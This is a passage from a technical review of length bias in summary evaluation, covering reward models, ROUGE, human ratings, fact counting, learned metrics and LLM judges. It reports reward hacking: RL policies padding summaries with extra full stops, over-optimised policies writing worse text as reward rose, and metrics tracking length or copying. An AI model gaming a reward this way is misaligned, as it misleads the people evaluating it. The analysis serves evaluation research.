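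A stronger preference for length does not fully explain the reward model's results. If that were its only difference from people, it should also have approved lengthening edits noticeably more often than they did. People's approval rate for these edits was 88.6%. Raising it by the reward model's shortfall on shortening edits, measured in log odds, would give about 93%, but the reward model's actual rate was 89.2%. The reward model may have missed some improvements in both kinds of edit, with the extra length making up for this when an edit added words.

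Some shortening edits may also have removed false claims. A reward model that did not detect these errors would have no basis for scoring the edited version higher, even if it had no length bias. The researchers could have checked this by separating edits that removed errors from edits that removed repetition.

The reward models could respond to content. When a labeller changed "a guy" to "my ex" in a summary about pining after someone, the score rose by 0.69, as much as doubling the length would add at b = 1, even though the word count stayed the same. In 97% of comparisons, the 6.7B model preferred original summaries to versions that swapped the roles of the people involved.

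### How often the longer summary wins

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different judges choose the same summary from a pair. They included a rule that always picks the longer summary as one of the judges. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so the agreement could not come from one model being better than another.

The first three columns of figures below are theirs, with standard errors. The last is a calculation from them, explained under the table.

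| Source of summaries | Labeller and length | 6.7B reward model and length | Labeller and labeller | Labeller and length, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 54.3% ± 2.3 | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 57% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 60.3% ± 1.1 | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 61% |
| 6.7B policy | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 59.8% ± 2.2 | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 63% |

For the 6.7B supervised model, the reward model scored the longer summary higher 60.3% of the time, and labellers preferred it 56.9% of the time. The reward model seems to have added its own bias to the labellers'. For the 1.3B supervised model, the two rates were nearly the same.

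Noise in the labels could also explain the difference. A tired or undecided labeller sometimes picks at random, and random picks favour the longer summary about half the time. This pulls the rate at which labellers choose the longer summary towards 50%. A reward model trained on many thousands of labels can average out much of this noise, so it may score the longer summary higher more often than any single labeller picks it, even if it has learned exactly the labellers' shared preference.

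To see how large this effect could be, suppose labellers share a common view of each pair and each label differs from it with probability e, regardless of length. Two labellers then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Labellers agreed 70.8% of the time for the 6.7B supervised model, so e is about 0.18. If the shared view favours the longer summary with probability p, a single label favours it with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Setting this to 56.9% gives a p of 61%, close to the reward model's 60.3%, so on these assumptions noise accounts for the whole difference.

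The noise explanation also predicts that groups of labellers agree with length more often than individuals. Some pairs had verdicts from at least three labellers. The most common verdict agreed with length 60.6% of the time for the 1.3B supervised model and 80.0% for the 6.7B policy, both higher than for single labels. For the 6.7B supervised model, the rate was 55.0%, slightly lower than for single labels. These samples are too small to settle the matter. The 80.0% figure has a standard error of 8.9 points, which suggests only about 20 comparisons.

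However, noise doesn't explain the result for shortening edits. If random errors pulled the human rate towards 50%, people's shared preference for those edits was stronger than 76.2%, and the reward model's 66.0% was further from it. The edit test is therefore better evidence than the agreement rates that the reward model had its own bias against shorter summaries.

### Flaws that don't depend on length

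Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs in which one summary was deliberately bad. In one test, the pair was a post's title and the same title repeated twice. The 6.7B reward model scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, and the 1.3B model did so 15% of the time. The repetition adds no information, so the larger model did worse on this test.

A length filter could make this worse, because a 14-token title would fall below the 24-token floor, but the same title written twice would have 28 tokens and pass. The regression wouldn't penalise the repetition either if the other summary also had 28 tokens, because the log length ratio would be zero.

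Another test added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a subreddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice. This time the 1.3B reward model did worse, scoring the version with the question higher 66% of the time, against 26% for the 6.7B model.

The question has about five tokens, so it would lengthen a 30-token summary by 17%. For length alone to produce a 66% preference, b would have to be above 4. Such a strong preference for length doesn't fit with the same 1.3B model rejecting the repeated title 85% of the time, even though the repetition doubled the length. A likelier explanation is that the model had learned to reward requests for advice, because most of the training posts were about relationships, where a good summary often ends with a question. The question would then be a spurious feature on r/tifu, and a 30-token summary would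 still be well under the 48-token limit after adding it.

The policies that Lee and colleagues trained often added extra full stops or spaces to the end of a summary, possibly because the reward models scored those summaries higher. The researchers removed the extra characters before people judged the summaries.

Strong optimisation can produce very bad text within the length limit. In one experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies much harder than usual against an earlier reward model, and labellers' ratings eventually fell as the reward rose. In an example from OpenAI, a 28-year-old man in San Jose posted that he wanted to take up gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary had fewer than 40 words, but they included "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically", a problem the post never mentions.

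#### Copying

The amount of copying in a summary predicted labellers' choices about as well as its length did. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. Labellers chose the summary with more copying 58.0% of the time for the 1.3B supervised model and 56.4% for the 6.7B one.

Copying was almost unrelated to length. In both sets of comparisons, the summary with more copying was the longer one about half the time. Correcting for either length or copying would therefore leave the preference for the other in place.

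Like the preference for length, a preference for copying may be partly justified, since a sentence taken from the post is usually accurate. That preference doesn't explain the success of the 6.7B policy, which copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size (46.0% overlap against 48.9%). The 1.3B policy, however, copied more than its supervised counterpart (53.3% against 49.0%).

The reward models also gave fairly high scores to sentences copied from the post. The 6.7B model scored the first two sentences of a post above its reference summary 26% of the time, and the first three sentences 44% of the time. These comparisons don't show whether the third sentence added useful facts or only more words.

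#### Accuracy or coverage

Labellers can also disagree about what makes a good summary. In the wedding-dress comparison, they preferred the longer summary four to three. At b = 1, length alone would give it a 65% chance of being preferred, so a regression could easily attribute its four votes to length. But if two summaries were 20 words each, one complete with an error and the other accurate but incomplete, labellers would still have to decide which fault was worse.

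In a similar case from the separate ratings, an 18-year-old asked whether the girl he had been seeing considered it a relationship. The reference summary got 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall. The post's title, used as a summary, got 7 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 2 overall. On the labellers' scale, a 4 for accuracy means the summary contains at least one substantial claim that the post doesn't support. The overall score of 6 therefore reflects a judgement that coverage matters more than that error. A reader who needed the facts to be right might reasonably have given a summary with that error a lower score, whatever its length.

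## News summaries: how people and automatic scores are misled

News summarisation has no equivalent of the 24-to-48-token window. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail, a widely used news dataset, are bullet-point "highlights" from the two outlets' websites, and the systems tested on it write summaries of very different lengths. Stiennon and colleagues used this dataset to see how well their Reddit-trained policies summarised news. On a scale of 1 to 7, labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 and "lead-3", the first three sentences of the article, an average of 6.23.

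### Why three copied sentences beat the references

The lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, with an average of 475 characters against 314. The researchers estimated the effect of this by fitting a straight line to each system's ratings and lengths, a simpler relative of the log-ratio regression they used for Reddit. For lead-3, ratings rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters, so its estimated rating at the references' length is:

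6.23 − (161 extra characters × 0.34 / 100) = 6.23 − 0.55 = 5.68

On this estimate, length accounts for about four fifths of lead-3's 0.69-point lead. But the references have a much flatter slope, 0.14 points per 100 characters. At that slope, lengthening them to 475 characters would raise their rating by only 0.23, to 5.77, so length would account for a third of the lead. The ratings give no basis for choosing between the two slopes.

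The table shows the same calculation for two other systems in the evaluation. The researchers did not make the estimates in its last two rows.

| System | Average length in characters | Rating | Points per 100 characters | Estimated rating at 314 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.54 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 | 5.68 |
| T5, trained on the references | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.91 |
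| 6.7B policy, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 6.46 |

T5, a language model trained to imitate the references, hardly needs a length correction because its summaries were almost exactly as long as the references. It still beat them by 0.38 points, so the references must have had faults unrelated to length.

The estimate of 6.46 for the Reddit policy at 314 characters is not believable. That length is more than four standard deviations (of 30 characters each) above the policy's average, and nobody knows what it would have written at that length. With T5's slope, the estimate would be 5.67. The policy had learned to write Reddit summaries of under 48 tokens and kept to similar lengths on news, so its summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers used ratings because the lengths overlapped too little for direct comparisons. They thought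 the policy would do better if it wrote more, which is plausible, but we can't tell from these data how much better.

To find out what was wrong with the references, the researchers read a sample of 143 judgements. Labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher in 20 of them, and two faults in the references explained most of these cases:

- Thirteen references omitted a key point of the article. Editors often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include headlines.
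- Ten contained information that was not in the article. Labellers had only the article to go by, so to them this information looked invented.

Excluding the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about half a point. This favours the references, because labellers preferred them by a similar margin in only seven cases, and those would stay in. The half point and the 0.55 points for length add up to more than the whole gap of 0.69, so the two explanations must overlap. A reference that leaves out a key point is likely to be shorter for that reason, and a length correction then removes an advantage that lead-3 deserved. Unsupported claims in a reference are a separate problem, because they would be there at any length.

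The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably and that using highlights as reference summaries may be a problem. This choice also affects automatic scores, because many of them measure how closely a summary matches its reference.

### ROUGE and the length of a summary

ROUGE is a family of scores for the overlap between a summary and its reference. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts individual words. If a summary has s words, its reference has r, and m words match, then:

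recall = m / r

precision = m / s

F1 = 2m / (s + r)

Recall never falls when a summary gets longer. This mattered little before 2015 because researchers usually set a common length for all systems. Some early benchmarks tested several lengths, but according to Shapira and colleagues, researchers mostly stopped doing this because they assumed they would need references at every length. Neural summarisers then began to produce summaries without a set length, and in 2016 Nallapati and colleagues proposed F1 as a fairer score because it can penalise longer summaries.

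ROUGE F1 doesn't always penalise extra words. Adding words raises F1 whenever the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1. Suppose a 50-word summary matches 20 words of a 50-word reference, for an F1 of 0.40. Another 20 words will raise the score if more than four of them match. With five matches, F1 rises to 0.42, even though the other 15 added words don't match and precision falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

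Sun and colleagues tested this on CNN/DailyMail by varying the length of summaries from four systems, including one that copies the start of the article and another that picks sentences at random. As length increased, F1 rose steeply at first, then declined slowly, and no system gained from writing more than 100 words. Most neural systems wrote fewer than that, so longer summaries could easily improve their scores. Comparing numerical representations of the texts instead of measuring word overlap didn't solve the problem, since similarity to the reference also rose with length up to about 100 words.

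Their remedy was to divide a system's F1 by the F1 of random sentence selection at the same average length. A ratio of 1.35 means the system scored 35% better than random selection. The table shows five of the 16 systems they re-examined. The last column, added here, subtracts the random score instead of dividing by it.

| System | Average words | F1 | Random F1 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
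| Extracted sentences, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 | 0.117 |
| Bottom-up abstractive system | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.52 | 0.140 |
| Pointer-generator with a repetition penalty | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 | 0.112 |
| Extracted sentences, uncompressed | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 | 0.113 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 | 0.105 |

Random selection gained five points (on the usual scale of 0 to 100) when its summaries grew from 43 to 85 words, although it chose content no better. Lead-3 ranked fourth of the 16 systems on plain F1 but eleventh on the ratio. The compressed system rose from joint thirteenth on plain F1 to third on the ratio, so compression had appeared to make summaries worse partly because it made them shorter.

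Dividing by the random score favours short summaries, though, because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, they can more easily beat random selection by a large percentage. If they had subtracted the random score instead, lead-3 would have ranked seventh, and the compressed and uncompressed systems would have scored nearly the same. Both calculations suggest that lead-3's fourth place was partly due to length, but the size of the effect depends on which one is used.

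Researchers who choose settings by ROUGE can also end up with longer summaries. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examines beam search, a common method that builds several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. With the usual tuning, beam search produced summaries averaging 82.3 tokens on CNN/DailyMail, where the references averaged 67.5. On a Reddit dataset, its summaries averaged 36.5 tokens and the references 26.2. According to the paper, beam search reached higher ROUGE scores on these datasets only by producing longer summaries.

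ROUGE also predicted labellers' preferences poorly. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised Reddit model, labellers chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score 56.9% of the time, and the longer summary equally often. For pairs written by the 6.7B policy, agreement with ROUGE fell to 49.9%, no better than chance.

### Ratings by people who had not read the article

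Human ratings of news summaries also rise with length. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate six systems' summaries of 60 articles. Average informativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with length, but the study compared only six systems, and they differed in many ways besides length.

A more controlled follow-up built every summary from complete sentences at the start of the article, up to a limit of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, so the method of choosing content stayed the same. Average informativeness ratings rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale as average length rose from 38 to 93 words. A longer extract contains everything in the shorter one and more, so a fair rater should find it at least as informative, and the rise isn't evidence of bias. The bigger problem is that workers' ratings of how efficiently the summaries made their point didn't offset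 this gain. Those ratings moved only between 4.32 and 4.58, with no clear pattern, so an evaluation that averaged the two would favour the longest extract.

*LenAtten* (2021) reports a similar rise in human scores for completeness when a model had to write longer summaries. Scores for correctness also rose, which is harder to explain by longer summaries having room for more facts.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* describes a more direct test for preferences that don't depend on the article. Crowd workers rated summaries by 12 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. In one condition, they saw the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information. In another, they saw only the summary and gave their general preference. Without the article, a reader can't tell whether a summary omits the main point or gets a fact wrong.

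The average ratings of the 12 systems nevertheless correlated at 0.926 between the two conditions. Length correlated at 0.833 with the ratings given without the article and at 0.875 with those given with it. Workers who had the article apparently rated the systems much as they would have without it.

Length explains only part of this agreement. With length held constant, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is still about 0.74 (a partial correlation calculated from the three published figures). This estimate is rough because it covers only 12 systems, but it suggests that workers also shared preferences for something else, perhaps fluency or a familiar style. Ratings of two models support this. GPT-3 (a 2022 version) and BART, a smaller model trained on the dataset, both wrote summaries averaging 69.5 words, but workers preferred GPT-3's by 3.72 to 3.58 without the article and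 by 3.76 to 3.52 with it.

A small check on four workers suggests that the high correlation reflects personal taste. It could also arise because a system that writes clear, detailed summaries may also select the right content, which would make both ratings high. But the workers' ratings with the article had an average correlation of 0.404 with their own ratings without it, and only 0.188 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries with the article. If the article had determined the ratings, people who had read it should have agreed with each other more.

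### Counting facts

The remedy in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* is to replace the overall rating with many small factual questions. The researchers split each reference summary into "atomic content units", each containing a single fact and the minimum context needed to understand it. Crowd workers then checked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. The score is the share of the reference's facts that they found:

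score = facts found / facts in the reference

Workers agreed much more on this task than on ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.76 for this task and 0.22 for ratings of how well summaries covered the article.

Padding can't raise this score. If the informative summary of the landlord post were the reference, it could be split into seven facts: he is selling, he wants the tenant out, the date is June, the lease runs to October, he offers a month's rent, and the two questions. The terse and padded summaries would both score 2/7, since each includes only the landlord wanting the tenant out and the question of whether the tenant must go.

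A longer summary can still score higher by including more facts, so the researchers also defined a normalised score. L is the number of words in the summary, R is the number in the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty:

normalised score = score × exp(min(0, (1 − L/R) / α))

With α at 2, an illustrative value, a summary 50% longer than its reference would keep 78% of its score. The penalty applies only to summaries longer than their references, so the padded landlord summary, at 28 words, would keep its full score.

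The normalisation can change a comparison considerably. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and matched 44.5% of the reference facts, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and matched 36.4%. After normalisation, their scores were almost level, at 34.9 and 34.1. GSum's extra words did contain more of the facts, and whether those facts justify 22 more words depends on the reader. The formula treats the reference's length as the target, and Sun and colleagues had rejected that kind of penalty because it assumes this length is ideal.

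The researchers chose α so that normalised scores would not correlate with length in their data. This removes length bias, but it would also remove a genuine advantage if the systems that wrote more were better summarisers.

Fact counting also depends on the quality of the references. A summary gets no credit for including the main point if the CNN/DailyMail highlight omits it, and a faithful summary loses credit for leaving out anything in the highlight that isn't in the article. At the same length, GPT-3's summaries matched 26.8% of the reference facts and BART's matched 36.7%. GPT-3 may have chosen less important content, or BART may have learned from its training data what highlights usually mention. This could also be why ratings made with the article had a correlation of −0.093 with the normalised fact score. Ratings and fact counts measured different things, and neither depends only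 on the quality of the summary.

How people divide a summary into facts also matters. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises content units because they have no systematic definition, so different annotators put different amounts of information into each. One annotator might count "wants me out in June" as one fact and another might count it as two. In a single evaluation this affects all systems alike, but it makes scores hard to reproduce. Language models can also write the units, and annotators in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) judged these to be similar in quality to human-written ones. Human-written units still worked substantially better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts.

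### Learned metrics that follow copying

Content units and ROUGE both need a reference summary. A reference-free metric is a model that scores a summary using only the source text, which avoids the faults of highlights but lets the model rely on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested several such metrics by comparing them with simple measurements that clearly do not judge quality.

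They give the example of a test set that contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker will agree closely with human ratings on this set, but it will fail once every text is grammatical. A metric can therefore correlate highly with human ratings because of how the test examples were chosen. They call a metric spuriously correlated with a feature if it agrees with people on the ordinary test data but not on a carefully constructed set, where it still correlates with the feature.

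For summaries, they examined two metrics of faithfulness, or whether the article supports the summary. FactCC was trained on summaries with artificial errors, and DAE on human labels of errors in words and phrases. The simple measurement was "density", the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. The data were human ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
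|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

FactCC and DAE both correlated more strongly with copying than with human judgments. Density alone matched those judgments about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Copying, like length, is related to quality, but it can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one with the same amount of copying.

Durmus and colleagues tested whether dialogue metrics, but not the summary metrics, followed length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On a dataset of conversations between people with assigned personas, one metric, USL-H, had a correlation of 0.506 with length and 0.496 with human ratings. On a dataset of everyday conversation, its correlation with length was −0.208, so it tended to score shorter replies higher. On a third dataset, a simple combination of length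 and perplexity agreed with people better than any of the learned metrics. These results show that length can account for much of a metric's agreement with human ratings, but whether longer replies score higher or lower depends on the data.

#### Comparing strong systems

The researchers then checked how often each metric ranked two summarisers in the same order as people did, first for all pairs of the 16 systems, then for pairs within a group of strong systems that copied relatively little (density below 30) and had human faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5. Their own metric, described below, is in the last row.

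| Metric | All pairs | Strong systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE looked good across all pairs of systems, but they did worse than random guessing at choosing between two strong summarisers. Comparing only strong systems works rather like a length filter, because once systems copy similar amounts, a metric can no longer succeed by ranking them on how much they copy.

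The group's narrow range of human ratings, from 4.5 to 5, may also explain part of the fall, because nearly equal systems are harder to rank with any metric. But that should only push accuracy towards 50%, so the results under 40% suggest that the metrics were responding to something negatively related to human ratings within this group.

Durmus and colleagues designed their own metric to avoid depending on copying. Its first stage turns an article and a summary into an internal representation, from which one part of the model predicts faithfulness and another predicts density. During training, the researchers reversed the learning signal from the density predictor before it reached the first stage, so the model learned a representation that helps to predict faithfulness but makes density hard to predict.

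This lowered the metric's correlation with density to 0.28. The retrained FactCC is a fair baseline because it used the same training data and underlying model but had no density predictor. Accuracy was 7 points higher than this baseline on all pairs and 31 points higher within the strong group. An accuracy of 59.2% is still low, but the improvement shows that human ratings in this group contained a signal that the older metrics did not detect.

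Someone could train a metric to ignore length in the same way. That might work well for faithfulness, because extra words don't make a claim true. It would be riskier for overall quality, because removing all information about length from the metric's representation of a summary might also remove information about how many facts the summary contains.

### LLM judges

LLM judges now do much of this work, but early ones were poor at detecting whether summaries contained the reference facts. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* tested G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model for a score, with a GPT-4 model from March 2023. On CNN/DailyMail, its scores for individual summaries had a rank correlation of 0.274 with the fact counts, compared with 0.468 for ROUGE-1. For ranking whole systems, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.779 for G-Eval and 0.788 for ROUGE-1. This result is weak evidence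 about current judges, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and fact counts favour ROUGE, which also depends on the reference.

A more recent evaluation, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), had five language models judge summaries from six sources, including themselves and human references, across five datasets. The judges scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, and agreed with human raters that the models' summaries were polished but less informative than the references. In the older CNN/DailyMail studies, raters had put the references below GPT-3 and lead-3. Raters and judges therefore don't always rank human references low, and the change may reflect different references as much as different judges. As with AlpacaEval, agreement between people and models doesn't rule out a shared bias.

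Some researchers now control length before an LLM judge compares the summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) studies whether LLM judges are biased by the overlap between human and machine summaries. It keeps only articles whose reference summaries have 95 to 105 words and prompts the language models for 100-word summaries. It counts words by splitting on spaces because models tokenise text differently. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a choice that changes with the order counts as a tie.

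This window is much narrower than the one for Reddit. Under the simple model of the Reddit filter with b set to 1, a 105-word summary would have a 52.5% chance of beating an otherwise equal 95-word one, so length could hardly affect comparisons inside the window. As with Reddit, though, the filter applies only to the references, and a model asked for 100 words may write more or fewer. References in CNN/DailyMail average about 55 words, so the 286 articles that remained from that dataset have unusually long references and may not be typical in other ways.

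Another approach is to tell the judge to ignore length. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a small Llama model scores summaries of legal cases and is told that "Length is irrelevant". The prompt forbids scoring a summary higher for being "longer or more detailed" or lower for being short. This serves the same purpose as the length budgets in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, but the instruction alone doesn't show that the judge ignores length. It could also stop the judge from rewarding useful detail, such as a fact that decides the case. The prompt partly guards against this by asking whether the summary captures the most important information "without padding or unimportant detail".

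It is therefore less certain than the older results might suggest that current judges still favour longer summaries. The 2025 comparison fits the older pattern, since a language model's ratings peaked at a greater length than factual consistency did. Studies that hold length nearly constant can't settle the question.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for answers about images, uses a simple measure that would also work for summaries:

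length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge with no length bias should score about zero on this measure if the two sets of pairs are equally difficult. On Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries, the 6.7B reward model scores 23 points and people score 12, assuming each edit was an improvement. Running an LLM judge on such pairs would show whether its score is closer to the reward model's or to people's.

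## Training a model on a reward that measures only length

To find out how much length contributes to a policy's success, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained a policy on length alone and compared the result with ordinary RLHF (*A Long Way To Go*, 2023; final version at COLM 2024). Their tasks were question answering and dialogue, not summarisation, and their policies started from Llama-7B, a small model from 2023. A summary has to stay shorter than its source, but an answer has no such limit, so extra words can keep adding useful content for longer. The exact numbers therefore don't carry over to Reddit summaries, but the experiments separate length from the rest of the reward more directly than a regression can.

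### Three datasets and a panel of simulated judges

| Dataset | What each pair contains | What makes one output the preferred one | Pairs | Average tokens | Preferred output is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Two answers to a general question | A person's judgement | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Two answers to a technical question | More upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Two replies in a conversation | A prompt that asked for a helpful reply | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

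The WebGPT pairs come from an OpenAI project in which language models searched the web to answer questions, mostly from a subreddit for simple explanations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, told labellers that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. The Stack pairs come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Hugging Face's processed version of these data, *StackExchange Paired*, includes at most ten pairs per question. For the third dataset, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had a language model write one reply under a prompt that encouraged the desired quality and another under a prompt that discouraged it. The first reply is labelled as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

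The preferred output is usually the longer one in all three datasets, but probably for different reasons. In RLCD, a model prompted to be helpful writes replies that are both better and longer. A judge's preference for length can't be the cause, because there was no judge. On Stack, experts may write longer and more accurate answers than casual users, or voters may simply like long answers. In WebGPT, the longer output is preferred about as often as in comparisons of Reddit summaries, where labellers chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time despite the length filter.

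Singhal and colleagues compared policies by having 12 simulated annotators choose between pairs of outputs on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The annotators come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which prompts several OpenAI models, the newest being the March 2023 version of GPT-4, to stand in for crowd workers. The original panel of 13 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. It preferred the longer output 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, so the panel may share a length bias with people. Hu and colleagues report one case in which GPT-4 chose a redundant answer to a simple question. In their study, people preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones almost as often as the judge did (61.6% against 65.8%). Singhal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put more weight on the reward scores.

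### The part of the reward that length doesn't explain

RLHF made the outputs longer on every dataset. The average rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward rose too, and Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the increase would remain among outputs of similar length. They sorted the outputs of the starting model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared the two average rewards within each bucket, and averaged the differences:

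non-length reward gain = Σ n_b × (trained_b − start_b) / Σ n_b

Here trained_b and start_b are the average rewards of the two models' outputs in bucket b, and n_b is the total number of outputs in that bucket.

Suppose answers of about 110 tokens score 0 and answers of about 230 tokens score 1, whichever model wrote them. The starting model writes a long answer 10% of the time and the trained policy 90% of the time. The average reward rises by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, but the two models score the same within each length bucket, so the non-length gain is zero. If the policy's answers also scored 0.1 higher than the starting model's at each length, the total gain would be 0.9 and the non-length gain 0.1, or 11% of the total.

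| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from writing longer answers, and only about 2.0% of it remained when outputs of similar length were compared. That figure is rough because the two models' lengths hardly overlapped, and a length bucket with outputs from only one model has no difference to measure. The researchers therefore also trained policies with three times the KL penalty, whose output lengths overlapped more with the starting model's, and the share remaining on WebGPT was then 15.1%. They write that improvements disappear at similar lengths in two of the three settings, which is nearly true of WebGPT but overstated for RLCD, where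 a fifth to a quarter of the gain remained.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the non-length share may be larger on Stack because technical answers depend more on features other than length. They also point out that the Stack policy had little room to write longer answers, since the starting model already averaged 203 tokens and the limit was 256. The trained policy averaged 257 tokens, which suggests that nearly all its answers reached the limit. Such a limit raises the non-length share by restricting the gains from length, even if the reward model rewards length as strongly as before. The 48-token limit on Reddit summaries could have the same effect.

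The WebGPT reward model's preference for length was about as strong as b = 1 in the simple model of the Reddit filter. Length alone raised its scores by 0.80 while the average length grew by a factor of 2.3, which gives b ≈ 0.80 / ln(2.3) = 0.96. By this rough estimate from averages, doubling an answer's length nearly doubled its predicted odds of being preferred.

The non-length gain measures the reward model's scores, not the quality of the answers. Like the regression for Reddit summaries, it can't separate useful facts from padding. However, labellers preferred the 6.7B Reddit policy to the supervised model at every summary length, whereas the WebGPT policy had almost no advantage within length buckets, even on the score it was trained to raise.

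### A reward that only counts tokens

For the main experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 100 and 212 tokens both score about 0.64. The score does not depend on the question or the answer's content. Training still included the KL penalty.

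The researchers also trained a version without the KL penalty. As a simpler comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Standard RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
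| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By win rate, standard RLHF, whose reward model was trained on thousands of human comparisons, did no better than the length-only reward, a formula that counts tokens. The differences between them could easily be chance, because a win rate over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

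Direct comparisons, which only the first version of the paper reports, were less even. The length-only policy won 48% of the time against the standard policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two policies that win 59% and 58% of the time against the same opponent should each win about half the time against each other. The learned reward therefore seems to have taught the standard policy on Stack something that comparisons with the starting model didn't detect. This fits with Stack having the largest non-length gain.

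#### Why it beat the longest of eight

Training on length must have changed the answers in some way besides making them longer, at least on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-only policy's answer (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time, against 56% for the policy. The gap was even larger on RLCD. If the panel simply preferred longer text, the longest samples should have done at least as well as the policy.

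Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the policy use its extra tokens well. A policy that reached 156 tokens by repeating itself would incur a large penalty, because the starting model would hardly ever write such text. The penalty is smaller if the policy adds something the starting model might plausibly have written, such as a further reason or an example. Someone who had to expand the terse landlord summary from 12 words to 28 without sounding odd might likewise mention June and October. The results without the KL penalty support this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where the answers got longer but won less often. On Stack the penalty made almost no difference.

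Other explanations are possible. The longest of eight samples may often be one in which the model drifted off topic, so this comparison could make length alone look worse than it is. Reinforcement learning might also improve answers regardless of the reward, for instance by making a policy's word choice less random. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the 56% came from training itself. The generation settings also discouraged repeated words, an obvious form of padding, for every policy.

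The judges may have been right to prefer the length-only policy's answers. As Singhal and colleagues note, answers of the right length are often more informative and useful. A reward for length can improve coverage if adding content is the easiest way to lengthen an answer. This benefit would probably run out sooner for summaries. Once a summary of the landlord post mentions the dates, the offer and the extra rent, there is little left to add except padding.

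Extra length can be useful or just padding in answers from the standard WebGPT policy. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options. Asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the starting model explained in 29 words, while the trained policy used about 175 and claimed that muscle control helps adults "to remain upright while sleeping".

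#### Shorter answers that did as well

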